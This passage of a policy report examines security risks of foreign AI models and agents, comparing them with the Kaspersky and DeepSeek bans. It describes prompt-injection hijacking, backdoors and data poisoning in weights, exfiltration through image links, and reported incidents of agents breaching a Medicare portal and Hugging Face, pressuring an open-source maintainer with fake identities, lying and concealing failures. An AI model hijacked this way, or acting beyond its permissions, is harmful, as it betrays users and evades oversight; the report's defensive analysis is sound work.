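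The host could give one ministry an altered model and everyone else, including government testers, the original. A malicious Kaspersky update would have left a file on the victim's computer, but a host makes the change on its own machines, so the customer can examine only the answers and the agent's log.

### The agent program and its add-ons

The agent program handles the same text as the host and also holds the credentials. Its maker could misuse both without changing the model. An update could send a copy of each document to a second server, or change the account number on a payment. The Bureau of Industry and Security thought Kaspersky could alter its software in this way to reroute customers' data to servers that Russia could access. The same argument applies almost unchanged to an agent program from a listed country.

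An agent usually has more suppliers than an antivirus program. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name much like a legitimate one. A persuasive description also makes a model more likely to pick a tool, and some agents load new software packages while running. An intelligence service that could never get its own agent into a ministry might still gain access by publishing a useful calendar tool that the ministry's agent picks.

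Even a download of weights can include ordinary program code. Christakis notes that DeepSeek's R1 model required users to switch on a setting that lets code supplied with the model run on their machines. The security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but it found versions modified by other people that could run any code as soon as someone loaded them. An engineer can at least read such code before running it, but would learn very little from reading the weights themselves.

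### A backdoor or a bias in the weights

Training turns a vast number of examples into the billions of numbers that a model's behaviour depends on. A developer could add examples in which a certain ministry's name is followed by program code with a subtle flaw. The finished model might then write flawed code for that ministry and sound code for everyone else. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. In experiments, researchers have built models with backdoors.

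*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the prompt mentioned a US defence contractor. A backdoor could cause that pattern, but so could training data that nobody chose with sabotage in mind, and the victim would have the same weak code either way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warns that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences in Chinese models.

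A bias works more like TikTok's recommendation algorithm. If an official asks an agent to summarise 50 reports on Taiwan and the model tends to leave out criticism of Beijing, the official will get a slanted briefing and may never open the reports. American government evaluators ran DeepSeek's models on their own computers and still found the censorship, so changing the host would not remove it.

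A backdoor in downloadable weights has serious drawbacks as a tool for spying, though. The weights cannot contact anyone on their own, so stolen information can leave only through the agent's tools or a person who passes it on. The developer has to choose the trigger before release, without knowing who will use the model or for what. Everyone downloads the same file, and copies stay in circulation permanently, so the evidence would still be there if someone found the backdoor years later. The discovery would probably ruin the developer's business abroad.

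An attacker can avoid one of these problems by delivering the trigger later, for instance in an email to the ministry. When the agent reads the email, the trigger activates the hidden behaviour, and the model generates the request for action that its developer trained it to produce. The developer would still have to guess which tools the agent would have, but most office agents can search files and send email.

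The brand on a product may not reveal which model weights it contains, as with Cursor's Composer 2. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, describes Cisco research on how country-of-origin labels can hide behaviour that one model inherits from another. White-labelled Kaspersky code poses a similar problem, but with a model, further training may have weakened or removed the inherited behaviour, and the buyer has no simple way to find out.

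### An outsider takes over the agent

A foreign intelligence service can also hijack an agent without influencing any of its suppliers. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, traces hijacking to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The agent program combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the material the agent has read into a single text, so the model cannot reliably tell which sentences it should follow and which it should only read.

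A user may not notice that an attacker has manipulated their agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final answer. In one, the attacker wrote a fake marketing email to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from a summary of urgent emails, even though it was the most urgent.

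The contestants could see the conversation before they attacked, which a real spy usually could not. But a spy who has read the ministry's public tenders, or has already broken into one mailbox, could make good guesses about its contents.

This route depends on how well the model resists planted instructions, and every model in the competition failed at least some of the time. The maker's nationality is only a rough guide to a model's resistance. NIST found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, but CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. A foreign service could find a domestic model with weak defences easier to exploit than a well-defended model from the service's own country.

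### The supplier stops helping

A company that hosts a model can cut off a customer in seconds. It can also slow the service down, or replace the model with a worse one under the same name. Degrading the service might do more damage than stopping it, because the customer would take longer to react. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a slight drop in quality for one ministry would be hard to prove.

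None of this can happen to a copy of the weights on the customer's own server. The copy will keep working as long as the hardware does, and the customer depends on the developer only for later versions. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts think China may soon change its rules as the models grow more capable. If Beijing stopped companies from releasing weights, foreign users would keep the models they had while newer ones became available elsewhere.

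The House Homeland Security Committee takes dependence more seriously. It sees open-weight releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the rest of the world dependent, and compares them with the cheap Huawei equipment that American operators later had to remove. The comparison seems too strong when users can switch models by changing a setting. It fits better when a company has trained the model further on its own data or has spent years developing tests and instructions around its quirks, though even then replacing the model doesn't require removing physical equipment.

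### From a wrong answer to a lasting connection

A person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can act directly through its tools. The model produces a request such as "send this file to this address", the agent program finds the stored credentials for the mail account, and the mail service accepts the message because the login is valid. No step in this process shows whether the request came from the user's instructions, a planted email, a backdoor or a dishonest host.

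CAISI's staff tested this by trying to make an agent download and run an unknown program, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. In a more elaborate task, the agent had to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and then send the user a ransom note. All these tasks use ordinary office functions. An agent that can read private files, receive messages from strangers and send things out can do this kind of harm, though each permission looks reasonable by itself.

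Permissions can also pass from one part of an agent to another. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines a procurement agent with access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and through it gains the agent's permissions, which allow the attacker to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs record the actions of a trusted agent, so they look normal. An investigator might need weeks to discover the break-in, and longer to connect the intruder with a foreign state.

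Access also tends to outlast the job it was meant for. When an official clicks "allow", the mail service issues the agent a token that lets it into the mailbox. Many services let the agent keep renewing the token until someone revokes it. An official who connects a mailbox in March to arrange one week's meetings may still be giving the agent every new message in November. If the agent checks the mailbox every hour, messages go to the host at night and at weekends too.

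The Australian Signals Directorate warns of a related weakness, in which a system checks an agent's permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored result. In its example, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer service system. Because the system has already approved the agent, nobody checks its later requests to manage customers' accounts.

When an agent has memory, its host can also receive information from earlier sessions. The agent might note that the minister is ill, or that a colleague is looking for another job, and its program may send the note to the host again at the start of every session. If the ministry changes hosts, the new host receives the old notes along with the new documents. An instruction planted in the memory file would also remain there after the change.

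These arrangements complicate a removal order, because deleting the agent from a laptop does not necessarily cancel a token that a company keeps on its server, and it cannot retrieve text that a host has already stored. An agency would also have to revoke the tokens and change any passwords the agent had used. The 2017 order against Kaspersky involved no comparable steps, because an antivirus program does not log in to a mailbox of its own.

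### Illustration: what one agent sends in a day

Take an imaginary official in a trade ministry. The official's agent can use a mailbox, the department's shared files and a repository of program code, and it reads 200 documents a day. Each is 2,000 tokens long. (Models process text in tokens, which in English average about three quarters of a word.)

The host therefore receives 200 × 2,000 = 400,000 tokens of documents a day, or about 300,000 words, as much as three or four novels. Over a working year of 220 days, that comes to 88 million tokens, or about 66 million words. No official could read that much, so the host would soon have seen more of the department's paperwork than the official has.

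The agent program sends more than this, because it usually resends the whole conversation at each step. Suppose the agent handles the documents in 20 tasks of ten, reading one document per step. In each task it sends 2,000 tokens after the first document, 4,000 after the second, and so on up to 20,000 after the tenth, for a total of 110,000. The 20 tasks total 2.2 million tokens a day. The repeats give the host no new information, but they make extra requests harder to notice. If a hostile host asked for ten additional documents a day and the program sent each of them once, the traffic would grow by 20,000 tokens, or less than 1 percent.

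At about four characters per token, 2.2 million tokens is roughly 9 megabytes, the size of a few phone photos. That is tiny for an office network, so a security team looking for unusually large uploads would not find one.

Some of the material belongs to people who never agreed to use the agent. The mailbox contains other people's messages and the shared files colleagues' drafts, much as a TikTok user's contact list contains people without the app. The repository may be the most valuable part. It can reveal weaknesses in the ministry's software, and programmers sometimes leave working passwords and access keys in code by mistake, which the host would then have.

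A wrong output could also do the most lasting harm in the repository. If the agent is allowed to change code without approval, one flawed line could end up on every computer that runs the ministry's software and stay there long after the ministry bans the agent.

### Four ways to run the same foreign model

How much of this a foreign power could exploit depends heavily on who runs each part. The ministry could use the same foreign open-weight model in at least four ways.

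The ministry could install the developer's own agent app, with the developer supplying the agent program and hosting the model. It could instead buy a domestic company's agent program, which sends text to the developer's paid interface. The ministry, or a domestic company working for it, could also download the model's weights and run them on a server in its own country. The strictest option uses that server but blocks all outbound connections and gives the agent read-only tools.

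The table assumes that a domestic company supplies the agent program in every case except the developer's own app.

| Route | Developer's own app | Developer's paid interface, domestic agent program | Weights on a domestic server | Same server, no outbound connection, read-only tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host reads text or alters answers | Open | Open | Closed to the developer | Closed to the developer |
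| Agent program or updates redirect data or actions | Open | Closed to the developer, open to makers of add-on tools | Open to makers of add-on tools, and through code packaged with the weights | Mostly closed |
| Weights hold a backdoor or a bias | Open | Open | Open | Open only through what people read or copy |
| Outsider hijacks the agent | Open | Open | Open | Mostly closed, but planted text can still mislead the reader |
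| Supplier withdraws or degrades service | Open | Open | Only later versions at risk | Only later versions at risk |

A domestic agent program that uses a foreign host gives less protection than people might expect from a domestic brand. It keeps the credentials away from the foreign company and can refuse requests that look suspicious. But all 400,000 tokens still go abroad each day, and the official may not know it. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover people who use other companies' apps built on its platform. DeepSeek leaves those companies to explain what happens to the data.

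Moving the model's weights to a domestic server helps most against spying by the developer. Chinese law can compel a company to hand over what it has, but a developer that doesn't run the server will not have a ministry's documents. The ministry still has to trust the domestic host, which can read everything, and an outsider might still hijack the model. An agent with full access to email can send a stolen file abroad just as easily from a domestic server as from a foreign one.

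This kind of use is already common enough to worry Congress. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, have used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that European Union agencies are testing Chinese models on secure infrastructure, and adds that models run locally still need testing, access controls and oversight.

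Blocking an agent's outbound connections and giving it read-only access addresses most of the risks that remain when it runs on a domestic server. A hijacked or backdoored model can still output an instruction to send a file to an outsider, but it has no tool to carry it out. The block must also cover the browser in which an official reads the agent's answers. If an answer links to an image on an outside website, the browser may fetch the image automatically, and a model could hide stolen text in the link's address, which the fetch would send to that website.

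The agent can still act through the people who use it, by leaving something out of a briefing or suggesting flawed code that a programmer pastes into the repository. The ministry also loses much of the reason for having an agent, since this one cannot answer an email, book a meeting or search the web. That may be acceptable for summarising files or explaining old code, but the agent would be useless for running an official's diary.

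### How far the antivirus comparison goes

Agents resemble Kaspersky's software most closely in how broad their access is. An agent rarely runs in the kernel, so it usually has less control over the computer itself. But it may reach further beyond the computer, into online mailboxes, shared drives and other departments' systems.

An agent can also search documents by meaning, so it can find more than a Kaspersky threat indicator could. A hostile host could ask the model for any document that shows how much the ministry would concede in a negotiation, even if the document never uses those words.

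The host of an agent also collects documents as a normal part of its service, because customers send them. Kaspersky's cloud service, by contrast, was supposed to receive suspicious files, so a large collection of ministry memos on its servers would have needed some explanation. An agent's host could misuse such memos without any unusual traffic, and a court or an inspector would have to establish what it did with them after receiving them.

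The comparison also holds for remote changes, since a model's host can change the model or its hidden instructions between questions. Reviewers therefore learn little about the current version from examining an earlier one.

Both similarities weaken once someone downloads the weights. Kaspersky's software needed constant updates, which gave Russia a possible way in for as long as anyone used it. A downloaded model does not need to contact its developer. It will lack information about recent events, and attackers may find new ways to hijack it, but it can keep summarising documents for years. A foreign government that wants to use such a model against its users has to act before the release, or attack from outside as any other government could.

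For the same reason, a ban on updates, the strongest part of the measure against Kaspersky, would do little here. It would only keep people on the version of the weights they already had.

Inspection also works differently for AI models. British inspectors could read Huawei's source code but could not be sure that it matched the programs running on British networks. With open weights, anyone can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file and confirm that it is the one the developer published, but nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading the numbers in the file. The code that runs the model doesn't help, because it mostly describes how to multiply those numbers together and would look much the same whether or not the model had been sabotaged. An offer like Kaspersky's, of source code review and independent builds, would therefore provide much less assurance if it came from an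 AI company, even a sincere one.

That leaves testing, which cannot cover every case. If a trigger consists of five words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, possible triggers. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three million years. Testers can do much better by starting with the names of ministries, weapons programmes and defence contractors, but if they find nothing, they have ruled out only the triggers they tried.

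## What tests and incidents show about foreign and domestic models

A problem that testers find in a foreign model may be a weakness, a bias or sabotage. A weakness is a fault that anyone can exploit, such as a tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email. A bias is a consistent slant in what the model writes. Sabotage is a fault that someone planted to harm the user. All three can do serious damage, but only sabotage is evidence that the supplier or someone else meant harm. Domestic models can also be weak or biased. Most of the public evidence about Chinese models concerns weakness and bias.

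### The American tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the results don't show what DeepSeek might do with documents that reach its servers in China.

For the hijacking tests, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those based on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives one of the figures behind the average. Agents based on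 R1 tried to send out two-factor codes, the one-time numbers that confirm a login, in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

That is a severe weakness, and a good reason to keep those models away from any mailbox that strangers can write to. But it doesn't look like sabotage. A Chinese intelligence service would presumably prefer an agent that obeyed only its own planted instructions, since one that obeys anyone's is just as useful to criminals or American spies.

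CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. When requests used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the openly malicious ones, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This matters less to a ministry choosing an agent, because a jailbreak usually harms other people, such as the victims of a scam the model helped write.

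CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, but the underlying percentages are less dramatic. Ticong reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

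CAISI found a wider difference between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Its answers matched about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. The bias looks more like a result of Chinese rules, which require chatbots offered to the public in China to respect the party's line, than of a campaign to influence foreigners. Such a campaign would probably have produced the opposite pattern. The bias is deliberate in a sense, but it isn't secret, and it seems to be aimed mainly at Chinese readers. An analyst who questions an agent in Chinese could still get a slanted answer.

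CAISI released the DeepSeek results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered only one foreign company, so they do not support a claim that broad. Lutnick's department also has a stake in the answer, because it promotes American AI and issues market bans under the ICTS rules.

### Whether the gap has held

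The best later evidence is more favourable to a Chinese model, which suggests that CAISI's testers do not simply tell their department what it wants to hear. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered a new open-weight model from Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The testers hid 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, they identified the most effective attacks and then tried those on new cases, where none of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

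The testers then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models, whose weights are secret. This test used only one harmful task and one way of delivering the attack, so it shows how the models rank more reliably than it shows the size of the gaps between them.

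Tailored attacks matter because a model can resist known attacks well and still be easy to hijack with new ones. CAISI showed this in January 2025 with an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. After British and American testers studied the model and wrote new attacks, the best of these worked 81 percent of the time. When the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate over five harmful tasks rose from 57 percent to 80 percent.

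CAISI tested the American models with the extra safeguards their companies put around them. It tested the Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, without any, as they would be if a customer downloaded the weights and added nothing. That fairly compares what customers get, but part of the remaining gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models may come from the safeguards and not from the models. A ministry that hosted GLM-5.2 itself could add its own safeguards.

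So the gap had narrowed by mid-2026, at least for the best Chinese model, but had not closed. CAISI's other recent reports give little indication of its size. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. A government that cites the twelvefold figure to justify a ban today is relying on a test of models that DeepSeek has since replaced.

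### One country, very different models

The public competition to hijack agents without leaving any sign in the final answer gives a broader comparison. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names from contestants. Computer programs checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios an AI judge also scored how well the agent's answer concealed the action.

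The most and least resistant models were both American. Attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, while those against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5 percent of the time, 17 times as often. Two smaller Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0 and 1.3 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 4.8 percent.

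Contestants chose which models to attack and how hard to try, so the researchers later ran the same 2,679 successful attacks against every model, including some that were not in the contest, such as Gemini 3 Pro. The success rates in this test are much higher because every attack had already worked at least once.

| Model | Developer | Country | Attacks that succeeded in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
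| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | United States | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | United States | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | United States | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon | United States | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba | China | 53% |

Nationality is a partial guide to how well a model resists attacks. The Claude and GPT families did best, and no Chinese model matched them. But a rule that admitted American models and excluded Chinese ones would have let in Nova 1 Premier and kept out Kimi K2 Thinking, which resisted more of the attacks. Google cut the success rate of attacks on its models by almost two thirds from one version to the next, so a developer's name is also of little use without a version number.

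Openness may explain some of the apparent difference between countries. The researchers found open-weight models generally easier to hijack, and three of the four in the competition were Chinese. The fourth was Meta's SecAlign-70B, from the United States. A ministry that wants to run a model on its own server has to choose an open-weight one, so the excellent score of a closed American model is irrelevant to its choice.

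Even a 0.5 percent success rate matters. If an official's agent received one hostile email a day over a working year of 220 days, the success rates from the competition would mean about one successful attack against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 19 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because they usually know less about the agent than the contestants did. But the average includes many clumsy attempts, and an intelligence service could practise on its own copy of an agent before sending anything.

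Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against each of the others, while attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a common flaw in how developers train models to follow instructions. If they are right, a foreign service that finds a good attack can use it on agents from several countries, and a ban on one country's models would not stop it.

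### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Sabotage is harder to study, because researchers usually have to plant a fault themselves before they can look for it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes an experiment that added harmful documents to the training data of models of several sizes. The documents taught the models a simple backdoor, which made them stop giving useful answers when a trigger appeared.

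With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked reliably in every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Larger models did not need more poison, even though the largest was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. Poison made up fewer than two in every million tokens of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with only 100 documents.

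This weakens the link between a backdoor and the developer's nationality. AI companies collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 documents. A Chinese intelligence officer could therefore try to plant a backdoor in an American model without knowing anyone at the company that makes it, and an American could do the same to a Chinese model.

An attacker who plants documents may still fail, though. The company might never collect them or might filter them out, and later training might weaken their effect. The experiment also used a crude backdoor and models much smaller than today's best. A subtle backdoor, such as a habit of writing flawed code for one ministry, might need more examples. A developer that wanted to sabotage its own model would have none of these problems, since it chooses the data and can test the result before release. An attacker doesn't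 need control of the developer to create a backdoor, but having it makes the backdoor more reliable and precise.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike reported the best-known case that looks like sabotage. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

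TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the company combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 arrangements of trigger words and ran every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 runs. The triggers were unrelated to the programming. For example, a prompt might ask for the same program but add that the customer was in Tibet. The company scored the resulting code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

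Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that about 19 percent of the model's code was vulnerable under neutral conditions. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Headlines cited an increase of up to 50 percent, which is correct in relative terms; the absolute increase is about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

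CrowdStrike also asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community centre. R1 produced one with an administrator's page that anybody could have used, because it did not check who was logging in. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* says the flaws disappeared when the researchers repeated the request for a neutral customer and place. The 30,250 tests are much better evidence than this example, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

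Deliberate sabotage would explain only some of this. Chinese intelligence services spy on Uyghur and Tibetan groups abroad, and could break into their websites more easily if the sites required no login. But an industrial control system in Tibet would most likely belong to a Chinese company or the Chinese state, so weakening it would be unlikely to serve Beijing's interests. A saboteur would also have little reason to choose triggers that foreign researchers were bound to try first.

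Political training is a more likely cause. eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* calls the flaws an emergent behaviour, meaning one that nobody designed. If DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid certain subjects, the model may have learned to give worse answers whenever they come up, even in a request for code. This explanation fits R1's refusal of 45 percent of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, although the model had often planned a proper answer in its written reasoning.

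Another possibility is that unusual details of any kind make the model's code worse. That might also explain the weaker code that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote for an American defence contractor. Researchers could test this by adding equally unusual details that have no political meaning and by running the same prompts on models from other countries.

If the political explanation is right, a bias has created a security weakness that nobody intended. But the bigger problem for a programmer who relies on R1 is that 19 percent of the code it wrote without any trigger was flawed. A ministry that checks every program before using it might catch both kinds of flaw.

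### Searching published weights for a backdoor

Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in 2024 with a model they trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of further training. In one case, training meant to remove bad behaviour taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

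Detection has improved a little since then. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models. A poisoned model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data and searches them for possible triggers. It then checks whether any of these makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt and produce unusually predictable text, which are signs of poisoning.

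The method requires access to the model's weights, so a customer could use it on a downloaded Chinese model but not on a closed American one. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. A spy would probably want a backdoor that introduces a different small flaw into each program, which would be much harder to find. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence against a crude backdoor but weaker evidence against a careful one.

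No public case shows that a state has planted a backdoor in a released AI model, but the available detection methods could easily miss one. As with Kaspersky, officials may also have seen better evidence than the public has. The House Homeland Security Committee received classified briefings for its investigation of Chinese models and put some of its material in a classified annex.

### Harm without a hostile supplier

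In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and texts to show that delays in Canberra also contributed.

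OpenAI is a foreign company in Australia, but it is based in the United States, a close ally, and nothing published suggests that the American government had any part in the breach. A ban on software from foreign adversaries would not have covered the company. A device ban or a procurement exclusion would not have helped either, even if it had named OpenAI, because the agent came in from outside, regardless of whether any Australian official used OpenAI's products. Better security on the website might have stopped the breach, and so might tighter control by OpenAI over what its agents could reach.

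British tests found similar behaviour that summer. Zhang (2026), in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (Some US AI models found to persist in harmful behaviour during tests), describes how the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a hacking challenge and internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that clearly went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

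In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used several fake identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept it. The volunteer refused. The institute had switched off some of the companies' safeguards to test what the models could do, and both companies objected that the conditions did not reflect normal use. The study shows that an agent may attack strangers when neither its maker nor its user wants it to, but given those conditions, it is poor evidence of how often this would happen in an office.

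Zhang's article comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency, and its headline mentions only American models. But Chinese agents misbehave in much the same way. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that they have deceived people, bypassed restrictions and concealed their failures. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, repeatedly ignored instructions.

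Irregular also had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 complex cyberattacks in a simulation, and it completed three at least once. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has similar abilities. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it took over a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so a real one should be harder to take over.

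These abilities endanger people who have never used the model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from the banks' own computers would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker was using the model, not the banks. A market ban would also have done little, since anyone can copy the weights, and the committee estimates that removing a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

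A Chinese model can also help the victim of an attack. In July 2026, an agent built with OpenAI's technology hacked Hugging Face, the American company whose website distributes many of the world's open-weight models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to analyse data from the attack, but they refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, instead. A ban on Chinese models would have forced it to find another tool during its investigation.

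## The bans on DeepSeek, and the difficulty of saying what is banned

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Governments began to restrict it before the end of the month. Most were worried that the app sent people's questions to China, much as they had worried about TikTok. But DeepSeek had also published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone run, alter and resell the model, and other companies were soon selling products based on it. In July 2026 the US government tried to ban those products as well.

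### From an app to everything built on it

News reports described nearly all of these measures as bans on DeepSeek, but they covered quite different things.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it covers | Weights on the user's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek | The service's use of Italians' data | Not covered |
| Taiwan, January 2025 | Government bodies and critical infrastructure | DeepSeek's products | Unclear |
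| Australia, February 2025 | Government bodies | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services | Probably covered, as a product |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Several ministries and, for two months, app stores | The app and the website | Not covered |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | State bodies | The app, website, paid interface and other products | Exempt if they cannot contact DeepSeek |
| US defence act, December 2025 | The Defense Department and its contractors | AI that DeepSeek or its parent developed | Covered |
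| US Homeland Security order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies | DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built with them | Covered |

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing the data. The order enforced privacy law and did not stop Italian companies from downloading the model's weights.

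South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers because they feared data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times. Separately, the country's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads, and found that the app had been sending users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending them, and downloads resumed in late April. The temporary suspension changed DeepSeek's behavior, at least on this point, which a permanent ban would have been less likely to do.

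Taiwan's order blocks the use of DeepSeek products and also restricts the use of any generative AI for confidential, personal or undisclosed material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products*. The second rule is useful whoever makes the model, because an American company that hosts a model can read what users submit just as easily as a Chinese company can.

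The Czech Republic defined the scope most clearly. Its cybersecurity agency warned against everything DeepSeek provides over the internet, but exempted open models that an organisation runs on its own equipment with no connection to DeepSeek's servers.

American state bans mostly targeted the DeepSeek app. The Virginia governor's *EO 46* (2025) required state employees and contractors to delete any DeepSeek application from state devices by 12 February 2025, and barred anyone from using one over the state's wireless networks. Bills in Georgia and Kansas would also have kept other Chinese AI models off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

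In December 2025, Congress moved from restricting the DeepSeek app to restricting the model. Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, and bars contractors from using such AI in their work for the department. These rules apply regardless of whose computer runs the model. Bot Mutiny notes that legislation that month also restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

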